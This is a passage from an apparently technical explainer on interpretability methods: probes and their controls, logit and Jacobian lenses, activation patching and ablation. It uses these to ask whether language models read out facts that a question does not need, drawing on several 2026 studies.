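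The last step matters because a residual stream vector has thousands of dimensions, enough for a probe to memorise its training examples. If one wording of a person's facts is in the training data and another is in the test data, the probe may identify the person instead of decoding the job. This probe also can't predict a job that was missing from its training data. Testing it on new jobs would require a different output, such as a vector to compare with the model's vectors for job words.

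The prompts need to include a second person with a different job, so that the probe has to decode which job is Ana's and not just that nursing was mentioned. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a related method, the binding probe. Ordinary probes first find the names and attributes, and the binding probe then matches them by comparing their vectors in a subspace where a name and its attribute have similar values.

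### Controls for a successful probe

Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do without a real relationship between the activations and the jobs. If accuracy stays above chance after the shuffle, the test is flawed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a stricter version, which gives each word a random label and uses it wherever the word occurs. A probe that does well on these labels is memorising words. This is a problem if the aim is to decode a category such as "works in healthcare", but not if the aim is to decode the word "nurse".

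Nadaf (2026, *Steerable but Not Decodable*) found that such a control can overturn a result. In a task about the colours of objects, probes ranked the right colour in their top ten more than 82% of the time. The control showed that this accuracy came from how often each colour occurred, and Nadaf rejected six apparent successes for this reason.

Researchers should choose the layer on data they don't use for the final test, because reporting the best layer on the test data makes an absent fact look slightly available. Suppose there are four jobs, 200 test prompts and no information about the job in any layer. Each layer's accuracy would vary around 25% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and the best of 32 independent layers would average about 31%. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

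Training the probe under one question and testing it under another shows whether the model represents the job in the same form in both cases.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Job question | Job question | The method can find the job when the model needs it |
| City question | City question | The job is present at the answer position in some linear form |
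| Job question | City question | The job is present in the same form as when the model needs it |

A failure in the last row is hard to interpret if the middle row succeeds. Under the job question, the model is about to produce "nurse", so the probe may learn a direction that represents the upcoming word rather than the fact about Ana. That direction could be inactive under the city question even though the fact is available in another form.

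The remaining control is a baseline trained on the question alone. A classifier that sees only "The city where Ana lives, in one word:" should predict jobs at chance. If it does better, the names or the wording are correlated with the jobs. A baseline trained on the full text is useful when the model has to infer the label, but not as a control here, because the text contains the word "nurse" and even a simple word count would find it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with a full-text baseline, and the probes did not beat it in every model and layer.

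*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these controls when decoding whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. It also probed the model before any training, to see how much could be decoded from a random network, and fitted probes to random vectors. In most tests, no noun or pair of names appeared in both the probes' training and test data.

### What a failed probe leaves open

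A failed linear probe shows only that the probe didn't find a linear encoding of the job at that layer and position. The network may encode the job nonlinearly or at a different position, or the probe may have had too few examples to find the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The job question is the positive control. If a probe with the same amount of training data can decode "nurse" at the answer position under the job question, its failure under the city question is stronger evidence that the job is not available there. With 200 test prompts, however, an accuracy of 25% has a 95% interval of about 19% to 31%, so the test could still miss a weak trace of the job.

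Nadaf's study shows that the result can depend on the decoder. In ten of the 72 combinations of task and model tested, decoding with the model's own output weights didn't recover the correct answer at any layer, but the model produced that answer when Nadaf added a task-specific vector to the activations. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of the ten, and no decoder found it in the other five. Those last five cases don't establish that the answer was hidden, because Nadaf applied the decoders to runs without the added vector, and the model may have begun to work out the answer only after the vector was added.

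### Reading activations with the model's output directions

The method that Nadaf used first is the logit lens, which requires no training. It treats the residual stream after layer ℓ as if it were the final one and computes a score for each token *t*:

$$\text{lens}^{(\ell)}(t) = \text{Norm}\left(x^{(\ell)}\right) \cdot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's output direction and Norm is the model's final rescaling step. If "nurse" ranks highly at some layer when the model is asked the city question, the activations at that layer encode her job in a form that would promote the word if the network stopped there.

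The logit lens works poorly in early layers, where the network may represent information in a different form. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this by learning a linear transformation and an offset for each layer that bring the layer's vector closer to what the final layer would produce. It then applies the output directions to the result.

A probe can succeed where the logit lens fails because it can learn any direction along which the activations differ, while the lens uses only the model's unembedding directions. Let *d* be the change in the activation at the answer position when Ana's job changes from "nurse" to "pilot". Ignoring the rescaling, the lead of "nurse" over "pilot" in the lens changes by $d \cdot (u_{\text{nurse}} - u_{\text{pilot}})$, where $u_{\text{nurse}}$ and $u_{\text{pilot}}$ are the two words' unembedding vectors. If *d* is perpendicular to $u_{\text{nurse}}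 - u_{\text{pilot}}$, the lead stays the same even though a probe could separate the jobs perfectly.

He and colleagues observed such a mismatch in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. For prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After 512 training steps, a probe on the final layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model chose the correct verb only at chance. The mismatch was largest early in training, and on several tasks the model's accuracy later rose to match the probe's. A finished model may therefore have smaller gaps of this kind for information it often needs, but training puts no comparable pressure on it to align an unused fact with the output directions.

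*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much information the lens misses. It trains a small nonlinear network to transform the activations before applying the output directions, and calls the resulting improvement the "probe gap". For Ana's job, a large gap at the answer position would fit the explanation that the fact reaches that position but is not read out. The gap would not prove this explanation, since later layers might still convert the information into a form that the output directions can read.

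### Details that the question never asked for

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested availability in a setting close to Ana's, but with images. They showed three vision-language models a scene of coloured shapes and asked a yes/no question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes at the answer position. In the best layer, the probes decoded nearly everything about the scene with near-ceiling accuracy, including the colours of background objects. The main exception was the target's location.

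The researchers kept all versions of an image in the same part of the data, so no probe was tested on a version of an image it was trained on. The question could still reveal something about the rest of the scene, because it described the target with just enough words to pick it out. For example, "gray rubber cube" implies that the scene may contain another cube. A baseline using only the question would show how much of the decoding accuracy such hints can explain. They are unlikely to explain near-perfect accuracy for background colours.

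The scores for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected things that could change the answer, such as noise added to the image. As the researchers included the scores of more tokens, they could recover more of what the question hadn't asked about, such as the sphere's material. At the final layer, this happens because the vocabulary contains many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so two different final vectors will normally produce different logits for at least some tokens. If a probe can decode Ana's job from the final layer, the job must be changing some logits. In that case, "not read out" can only mean that the job doesn't change the logits of the relevant answers.

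### Decoding the right value when the model is wrong

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies information that a model needs but fails to use. Each prompt assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for the value of KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong word to make mistakes more likely. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of the prompts correctly.

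The researchers trained a linear probe at the answer position on half of the trials. They tested it on trials from the other half in which the model had chosen a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates. After the final layer, the probe recovered the correct word on 73.9% of these trials, against about 2% expected by chance. After layer 18, it recovered the correct word on only 8.3%, so anyone who probed only the middle of the network would have concluded that little information about the word had reached the answer position.

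The 73.9% figure is based on roughly 200 selected trials. These exclude the trials the model got right and the 36% of errors in which it produced something other than a candidate word. The figure was also the highest across four settings. It was 39.0% with 512 filler tokens, and 35.4% and 12.4% in a harder task that gave one key several values in turn.

Selecting only the error trials also changes how often each word is the correct answer. If the model misses some words more often than others, those words make up a larger share of the selected trials, and always guessing the most common one would be right more than 2% of the time. When Karim and colleagues convert accuracy into an amount of information, they assume that all words are equally likely, so they treat the result for error trials as a rough indication.

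Another problem is that the model's error can reveal the correct answer. The prompt assigns only two words, so when the model wrongly favours KEY2's word, the correct answer is the other one. A probe could learn to pick the assigned word that the model doesn't favour, without any representation of which word belonged to which key. The model was wrong on 80% of trials, so this rule would often have worked in training too. The rule should fail on trials that the model gets right, so comparing the probe's accuracy on correct and incorrect trials would help detect it. The probe's accuracy of 73.9% is still strong evidence that some information about the correct word was present at the answer position, but it is weaker evidence that the model had correctly matched the word to KEY1.

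To locate the failure, Karim and colleagues copied component outputs from runs with random filler into runs with the misleading filler. In the instruction-tuned model, copying the attention output at layer 33 increased the correct word's lead by 3.4 logits, and copying the last feed-forward layer's output reduced it by 3.3. The reduction means that the feed-forward layer's output favoured the correct word less with random filler than with misleading filler, so this output doesn't explain why the misleading filler caused errors. Karim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer.

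### When decodable information has little influence

Researchers warned before current models existed that a model may not use what a probe can decode. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes an early test in which Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the directions that encoded a property, removed them from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active parts. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour much less often than removing features chosen partly by how active they were.

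In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) measured both how well a signal could be decoded and how much it influenced the model's answers. Their prompts made a false claim with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple") and then asked for the colour. Models followed the confident claim more often. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference as an authority direction. Swapping the values along this direction between matched prompts, at eight layers of Qwen2.5-7B, closed 68% of the gap in how often the model followed the claim, so the direction did influence answers in this task.

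They then tested whether a direction learned from facts about states also worked for facts about countries, and vice versa. It separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995 to 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-authority prompt scores above a randomly chosen low-authority one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | From states to countries | From countries to states |
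|---|---|---|
| AUROC across layers | 0.995–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Effect of authority on source choice in the unedited model | 0.454 | 0.492 |
| Largest effect of swapping values along the transferred direction | 0.014 | 0.038 |

The models in this test did use authority, since it changed their choices substantially, but the direction that decoded it had little influence. So even if swapping values along a "nurse" direction leaves the answer unchanged, Ana's job might still influence the model through another direction.

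The comparison with the colour task isn't entirely fair, because the state and country test changed one layer at a time, and single-layer swaps had smaller effects in the colour task too. But a direction also had less influence on a different task when the method stayed the same. In a separate test that used the eight-layer method on questions about what objects are made of, a direction from the colour task closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for a direction from the object-material task itself.

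In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) compared information inside and outside the directions used to produce the output. They asked five speech models to identify a speaker's emotion from four lettered options, using two collections of recordings. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and collection, the models' answers were 47.4% correct, while a probe at the answer position was 75.2% correct.

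Some of this difference came from how the model chose between its answer scores, not from unread information. A model may favour one letter regardless of the recording, so its scores can contain more information than its top choice shows. For Qwen2-Audio on one set of recordings, fitting a better decision rule to the same four scores raised accuracy from 70.3% to 90.0%, and a probe on the full vector reached 95.9%. For Phi-4-MM, the corresponding figures were 27.9%, 35.4% and 72.2%, so most of the information lay outside the scores. So a probe outperforming a model's answers does not by itself show that some information was not read out.

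To separate the two cases, Peng and Nuchged used the output directions of the four letters. At the final layer, one can split the vector into two parts:

$$x = x_{\text{read}} + x_{\text{rest}}, \qquad x_{\text{rest}} \cdot (u_i - u_j) = 0 \text{ for any two letters } i, j$$

The second part, which lies outside the letters' directions, cannot directly change which letter scores highest. The researchers applied the same directions at an earlier layer, where the split is only approximate because later layers can still move information between the parts. A probe on the second part still identified the emotions of new speakers with 48.1% to 94.9% accuracy, while chance was 25%.

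They then paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, and swapped a four-dimensional part of the activations between them. Swapping the part along the letters' directions changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than a random swap of the same size. Swapping the four outside directions that were best for decoding emotion changed it at most 2.1 points more often than the random swap. Both swaps used the same recordings, layer and number of dimensions, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing a probe's accuracy with a model's answers.

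These results concern only the outside directions the researchers chose and an emotion the question asked about. They also depend on the layer. In Qwen2-Audio, on one set of recordings, the outside directions had their greatest influence at layer 20, where swapping them moved answers to the other recording's emotion about as often as swapping the letters' directions did. Swapping the outside directions raised that emotion's score by 0.19 logits relative to the random control, usually too little to change the answer. Counting changed answers would therefore miss most of this influence, and an unused fact is even less likely to change the answer.

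## Testing whether the fact has causal influence

To test whether the answer depends on a fact, researchers change the fact's representation inside the network, run the rest of the computation as usual and measure the effect on the logits.

### Patching Ana's city

The standard intervention is activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the model. In this example, the prompt is "Ana lives in Lisbon. Ana works as a nurse." followed by a question about either her city or her job. The fact to change is her city, which is relevant only to the first question.

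1. Run the prompt with "Madrid" in place of "Lisbon", and save the residual stream vector at "Madrid" after a chosen layer.
2. Run the original prompt and record the lead of "Lisbon" over "Madrid" in logits.
3. Run the original prompt again, overwrite the vector at "Lisbon" with the saved one at the same layer, and record the lead that results.

The same saved vector works for both questions, because the text before the question has the same activations in both cases. Patching before the first layer gives exactly the same result as changing the word. Patching after a later layer may have less effect, because the tokens after "Lisbon" have already received information from the original word.

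Let $m_q$ be the lead of "Lisbon" over "Madrid" under question *q*. The effect of the patch is

$$E_q = m_q^{\text{original}} - m_q^{\text{patched}}$$

Overwriting a vector can disturb the model whatever the new vector contains. To estimate this, researchers repeat the third run with a random change of the same size and call its average effect $C_q$. Task selectivity, corrected for this disturbance, is then

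$$S = (E_{\text{city}} - C_{\text{city}}) - (E_{\text{job}} - C_{\text{job}})$$

In an invented example, the patch moves the lead from 10 to −8 under the city question, while a random change moves it from 10 to 9. The corrected effect is 18 − 1 = 17. Under the job question, the patch moves the lead from 1.0 to 0.4 and a random change moves it from 1.0 to 0.8, so the corrected effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Selectivity is 17 − 0.4 = 16.6 logits.

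Zhang and Nanda divide the patch's effect by the difference between the two unpatched runs, so a score of 1 means the patch accounts for all of that difference. This doesn't work for an unused fact, because if changing the word itself moves the lead by only 0.02 logits, an error of 0.02 logits gives a score of 1. Effects under the job question are easier to interpret in plain logits.

Probabilities are a poor substitute for logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same two-logit change can add one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability. The words of an unused fact start with very low probabilities, so a plot of probabilities could show almost no change even if their logits rose by several points.

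The difference between two logits can also mislead. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately pushes all the logits closer together, which shrinks the lead of "Lisbon" just as a successful patch would. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. For the job question, the logit of "nurse" also needs checking.

### What each way of removing a fact disturbs

Patching swaps one value for another. Researchers can also remove the fact altogether, but every method of doing so changes something else as well.

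| Method | What happens to the fact | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | The model never processes it | The prompt's length, the positions of later tokens and anything else the sentence said |
| Swap the value in the text | Another value takes its place | Whatever the model associates with the new value; effects common to both values stay hidden |
| Block attention from the start | No later token can read it | Later tokens also lose the rest of the blocked text, and their attention shifts elsewhere |
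| Block attention after the text has run | The question's tokens cannot read it | The same, except that later tokens in the text keep what they have already read |
| Replace activations with zeros or an average | Its content disappears at that position | All other information in the same vector, such as grammar |
| Patch in another value | Another value takes its place at one position and layer | Copies of the old value elsewhere may conflict with the new one |

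Blocking a head's attention to the fact increases its attention to other tokens, because the weights must still sum to one. If the fact held 40% of the head's attention, blocking it multiplies every other weight by about 1.7. The answer might then change because the head attends more to another token, even if it took nothing useful from the fact.

Zero is not a special value in a network, and a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the network normally processes. An average is somewhat closer to normal. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from a real prompt, partly to avoid unusual activations and partly because the choice of prompt determines which information changes.

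Zhang and Nanda compared such swaps with an older method that adds random noise to a fact's tokens. In their search for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. On the sentences about Mary and John, noise made one early head appear to harm the model's performance, although earlier work had found that the head helps. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study.

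Removing a fact can also remove other information the model needs. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a record such as "Duration = 12 hours", followed by an update that set the duration to 18 and told the model to use the earlier unit. The old number is then unused, but the model still needs the unit from the same record. Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer, such as "18 hours", on all 60 prompts when only the old number was hidden, on 36 when the whole record was hidden, and on three when the record was deleted.

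In all eight models tested, hiding the whole record increased the new value's lead over the old one, but six of the models gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit, while others gave the right quantity and then failed to stop. A score comparing only the two values would not have detected these failures.

### Traces in later tokens

The gap between 36 and three complete answers suggests that hiding a record is different from deleting it. Zhou and colleagues studied this difference in the KV cache, which stores the vectors attention heads need from earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. They let the model process the whole text first, then blocked attention to the old records while it processed the question and wrote its answer. By then, the tokens after those records had already attended to them.

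The main test uses 600 cases adapted from MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several linked facts. In one example, the text states that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. The answer to who employs the creator is now "Pixar", but according to the earlier records it is "Dark Horse Comics". Hiding the old creator record removes a link needed to answer the question about the earlier records.

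The researchers then changed the later tokens in two ways. In one, they recomputed those tokens with the old records hidden, without moving anything. In the other, they removed the hidden entries and closed the gap without recomputing the later tokens. The table gives accuracy on the historical questions.

| Model | Full access | Old records hidden | Hidden, later tokens recomputed | Hidden, gap closed |
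|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Recomputation lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points, while moving the tokens had almost no effect. The later tokens must therefore have contained information from the hidden records. Recomputation raised accuracy on the updated questions by 7 points in Qwen3-4B and 11 in Qwen3-32B, so the same information had interfered with those answers. The gain in Llama-3.2-3B was smaller and uncertain.

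If researchers block attention to "nurse" only after the model has processed Ana's prompt, later tokens in the prompt may already carry information about her job. An unchanged answer then shows only that the model can give it without the question's tokens attending directly to "nurse", and her job may still influence the answer through the other tokens. To remove the fact from those tokens too, researchers have to block attention to "nurse" from the start.

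Patching can miss these traces too. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule, such as cancelling an order only if it is pending, together with the order's status. Updating only the status's cached vectors had no useful effect on Llama-3.1-8B's decision, but recomputing everything after the status changed the decision completely. Across three models, copying the eight most influential later positions produced 74% to 79% of the full change, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random positions.

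Updating the status's own vectors produced about 14% of the full change in Mistral-7B, so Li's conclusion that they drive less than 1% of the decision is too general. Li also found that they matter more when the question only asks for a stated attribute, as Ana's questions do. Li's context also contains the rule, so later tokens can compute the decision early, whereas the tokens before Ana's question can store only information about her.

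### Attention to records the answer does not need

Blocking attention from the start can also test whether attention weights identify the facts an answer depends on. *Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) does this with records whose relevance is known. In one task, the text contains several values for the same key, and only the last is correct. The earlier values are unused facts that match the question as well as the correct value does.

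Allchin first trained five small transformers on this and related tasks. For each prompt, he took the smallest set of text blocks that received 90% of the attention from the answer position. In all five models, this set contained at least one outdated record on every prompt. The set included 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, although interventions identified only about one and a half blocks per prompt as evidence for the answer.

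He repeated the test on pretrained models with sentences such as "The code for NARO is 4821." Each prompt had 16 records, two of them outdated, and the model had to choose between written answers. The last two columns cover only prompts that the model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | Outdated record gets more attention than the current one | Answer changes when the current record is hidden | Answer changes when a random record is hidden |
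|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% | 100% | 1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% | 100% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 45% | 100% | 5% |

The current record alone was enough to produce the right answer on every prompt in the last two columns. Some of the attention to outdated records comes from a general tendency to attend to the start of a text. After a correction for this, the outdated record still received more attention on 29% to 65% of prompts in the first three models.

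These results show that the answer doesn't need the outdated records, but not that those records have no influence. When Allchin hid the current record, the models chose an outdated value, so they could still use that value. An outdated record could also reduce the right answer's lead on every prompt without ever changing the choice. In Gemma-2-9B the influence was plainly harmful, because keeping only two records, chosen by a small network trained to select the relevant ones, raised accuracy from 56% to at least 98%.

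Low attention can also mislead. In a task where one record points to a second and the second to a third, one of Allchin's small models resolved the middle step before the answer position. A selector trained to imitate attention at the answer position never kept the middle record, and the model answered 37% of prompts correctly. With a selector trained on the records needed for the answer, it answered 99% correctly.

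### Three facts and two instructions

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) provides the most direct test of selective influence by holding a set of facts constant and changing the question. Each prompt states three facts about a small graph: whether the connections A→B, B→C and A→C are present or absent. Made-up words such as "Pibepaka" replace the letters, so the model can't already know the connections.

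One question is whether A→B and B→C are both present, which would form a path from A to C. The other is whether the direct connection A→C is present. Each fact therefore matters for only one question. The facts come first, then the question, then a response key showing which of two letters means true, so both questions have the same two possible answers.

This makes the test stricter than Ana's. Her city can influence the job question without making any wrong answer likely, because "Madrid" is not a job, but an irrelevant connection in the graph could directly make the wrong letter more likely.

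To change a fact, Mohapatra and Bassett ran two prompts that differed only in whether one connection was present. They took the difference in activations over the whole statement and added it to the original run before layer 12. If the two runs match up to the question, this is the same as patching. They then measured how far the answer moved towards the letter the changed fact supported.

Their two controls used the same difference in activations but shuffled its dimensions and flipped some of its signs at random. This keeps the size of the change at every token but destroys its content. They subtracted the controls' average effect under each instruction, then subtracted the irrelevant effect from the relevant one. For A→B and B→C, they used only graphs in which the other half of the path was present, so the changed fact determined the answer to the path question.

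The experiment covered 12 sets of made-up names, with 192 prompts for each. Gemma-2-9B answered 99.1% of the unmodified prompts correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 98.0%. The results are in logits, with 95% intervals for selectivity.

| Model | Changed fact | Task selectivity | Reduction after restoring later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | A→B | 13.1 (12.5–13.7) | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | B→C | 14.1 (13.4–14.9) | 6.0 |
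| Gemma-2-9B | A→C | 17.2 (16.8–17.7) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | A→B | 36.5 (35.2–37.9) | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | B→C | 37.6 (35.9–39.0) | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | A→C | 52.5 (50.8–54.4) | 51.3 |

Qwen's logits are further apart than Gemma's, so its larger figures don't mean that it is more selective. In a related task, making the model give the opposite answer moved the margin between the two letters by 48.2 logits in Qwen and 18.0 in Gemma.

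The last column comes from a second intervention, called downstream restoration. The researchers left the changed fact in place but reset the activations at the response key, up to and including the answer position, to their values from the unmodified run, at layer 23 in Gemma and layer 32 in Qwen. For A→B in Gemma, this reduced selectivity from 13.1 to 6.4, while a scrambled change of the same size gave 13.3.

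Restoration removed nearly all of the selectivity in Qwen and about half in Gemma. The difference may reflect the choice of layer, since attention heads can reread the changed fact in 19 layers from that point on in Gemma but only eight in Qwen. Some reduction was bound to occur, because the restored positions include the one that produces the answer. The result shows that those activations carry the selective effect by that layer, but it doesn't identify the step that made the effect selective.

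### What selectivity leaves out

Mohapatra and Bassett plot the effect under each instruction, but they give numbers only for the difference between the effects, the selectivity, which is hard to interpret on its own. A selectivity of 14 could mean an effect of 14 when the fact is relevant and zero when it isn't, or effects of 17 and 3. In the second case, the supposedly unused fact still moves the answer by three logits, enough to multiply the odds between the two letters by about 20.

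Even an irrelevant effect of exactly zero could mean either that no component responded to the fact or that two components cancelled each other. Selectivity would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires removing the suspected suppressor and checking whether the fact's influence returns.

The study does report how strongly individual attention heads responded to relevant and irrelevant facts. This part used simpler instructions that asked whether the connection in Fact 1 or Fact 2 was present. For each fact, the researchers compared prompts where it was present with prompts where it was absent, and averaged the squared change in each head's output at the answer position.

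They also edited the instruction inside the network, while the written prompt still asked about Fact 1. They averaged the difference in activations between the two instructions, from the fact's number in the question to the end of the prompt, and added it before layer 12. In both models, this switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers and preserved it on all 512 where they had the same answer. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers.

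| Head | Response to Fact 1, before → after the edit | Response to Fact 2, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 26 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, layer 32 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The same heads responded mainly to Fact 1 before the edit and mainly to Fact 2 after it. Before the edit, they also responded weakly to Fact 2. The figures are squared, so we take square roots to get the typical size of that response, which was 11% to 40% of the response to Fact 1.

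This pattern fits withholding, in which information about the question determines which fact the heads read. But it would also appear if the heads only carried the answer. When the question is about Fact 1, changing Fact 1 changes the answer, so any head that carries the answer will respond to Fact 1 and not to Fact 2. This explanation is serious because Mohapatra and Bassett chose these heads partly for activations that differed between true and false answers. A test for withholding would need heads that read the facts before the model has computed the answer.

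The switch is spread over much of the network, and no single head controls it. With the edit in place, resetting one of these heads to its original output recovered only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift between the two answers. In the last third of the layers, the median head had moved most of its response to the newly requested fact.

A fact's influence can also depend on what later components do with a head's output. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same small change to one head affected a later head more than twice as much under the direct-connection instruction as under the path instruction. So a weak effect on the answer does not necessarily mean that the model read the fact less.

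In another test, versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph tasks had to say whether two connections were both present. The researchers made the same change to a head's output, representing the first connection, with the second connection present and with it absent. When the second was absent, the first could not affect the answer, but a later head's squared response to the change was still 71% as large in Gemma and 65% as large in Qwen as when the second was present. After correction for the controls, the response for one of the two connections in Gemma was slightly larger when that connection could not affect the answer.

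### Supporting a claim of no influence

To support the claim that a fact has no meaningful influence, researchers need to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment can produce one even when the fact does have influence. If the margin for Ana's city under the job question is 0.5 logits either way, an interval from −0.2 to 0.4 supports the claim, but one from −0.6 to 0.8 is inconclusive.

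The margin should be small compared with the effect the fact has when it is needed to answer the question. Random patches help show what margin is realistic. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a study of how language models learn the direction of cause and effect, fixed its thresholds before collecting the data for each stage. Patching three randomly chosen heads gave a score of about 0.4 on its measure, so with a threshold close to zero, such background effects would have counted as findings.

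Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If changing the city raises the score of "nurse" for half of the names and lowers it equally for the rest, the mean effect is zero. Researchers can detect such influence by also comparing the average absolute effect with that of random patches.

The test must be able to detect a real effect. For Ana, the positive control is the same patch at the same layer and position under the city question, where it should make the model answer "Madrid". *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much sensitivity can vary. Its positive control removed a direction that should help a model predict a particular word. The test detected the damage every time in layer 8 of Pythia-160m, but only 7% of the time in layer 8 of the larger Pythia-410m. In 93% of the Pythia-410m cases, the removal damaged predictions of that word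 less than other predictions, so the control failed.

A positive control with an effect of 17 logits is weak evidence that the experiment could detect an effect of 0.5. One way to test its sensitivity is to patch in only a small fraction of the difference between "Lisbon" and "Madrid" under the city question, and find the smallest change that the experiment can reliably detect.

The interval also has to reflect the number of independent facts, because rewording a question about the same person doesn't provide a new fact. Mohapatra and Bassett grouped prompts that used the same made-up names, drew 12 groups at random with replacement, recalculated the effect, and repeated this 10,000 times to obtain the interval. If every prompt in a group gave the same result, treating all 2,304 prompts as independent would make the interval about 14 times too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026)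 describes a patching result as an average over a population of intervention tests, so a finding of no influence applies only to the kinds of fact, question and position that the researchers sampled.

Researchers must also check that the patch replaced the content of the fact and didn't just break the task. The simplest check, which *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) includes, is to confirm that patching nothing reproduces the original output exactly. Copying "Lisbon" from a prompt that differs only in an unimportant earlier word should have little effect, while copying "Madrid" should make the model answer "Madrid" to the city question. If the lead of "Lisbon" shrinks but "Madrid" does not become the answer, the patch may have damaged the vector without replacing the city. The model should still answer "nurse" to the job question after the patch.

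A random change of the same size shows how much of the effect disturbance alone can explain, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) argues for experiments on a vision model. This control is fairly weak for a language model, because a random direction may affect few of the components that a real fact would. Patching in a different real fact, such as another job, is a stricter control.

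Patched activations can lie outside the range that a network normally produces, even when its behaviour looks right. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with several common methods. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the average, in units of the normal variation in each direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags distances above 2 by default, but that threshold needs calibration because ordinary vectors in *d* dimensions typically lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the average. An unusual activation could give the fact influence it doesn't normally have. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that patching part of a vector can activate a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is.

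Finally, a patch can have no effect because the fact reaches the answer by another route. If the text states twice that Ana lives in Lisbon, changing one statement may not change the answer because the other is sufficient. When Allchin added copies of the relevant record, hiding any one of them no longer changed the answer. Removing a component has a similar problem when other components partly compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost effect.

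Changing every mention of the city in the text avoids these problems, because all later tokens then receive the new value and no component is missing. If the logits stay within the margin, switching between the two cities has no meaningful net effect across all routes combined. A null result from a patch at one position supports only the narrower claim that the answer doesn't depend on the city through that position and layer.

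## Evidence that unused facts are not read out

Suppose the question is about Ana's city, and her job goes unused because nothing reads it out. The job should then be available where the prompt states it, but little of its content should reach the answer position unless the question needs it. Whatever does arrive should have little effect on the answer about her city.

The matched-prefix design shows that the fact is available in any model that can answer the job question. The other two predictions are that an effect is small, so each needs a comparison with a question that requires the fact. If attention carries information about her job to the answer position under the job question but carries very little of it under the city question, a suppressor at that position would have little to cancel under the city question.

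### The Jacobian lens

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimated how a small change in a middle layer's vector affects the final layer. They averaged this effect over pairs of positions in a thousand prompts:

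$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, p,\, q \ge p}\left[\frac{\partial x_q^{(\text{final})}}{\partial x_p^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}_J^{(\ell)}(t) = \text{Norm}\left(J_\ell\, x^{(\ell)}\right) \cdot u_t$$

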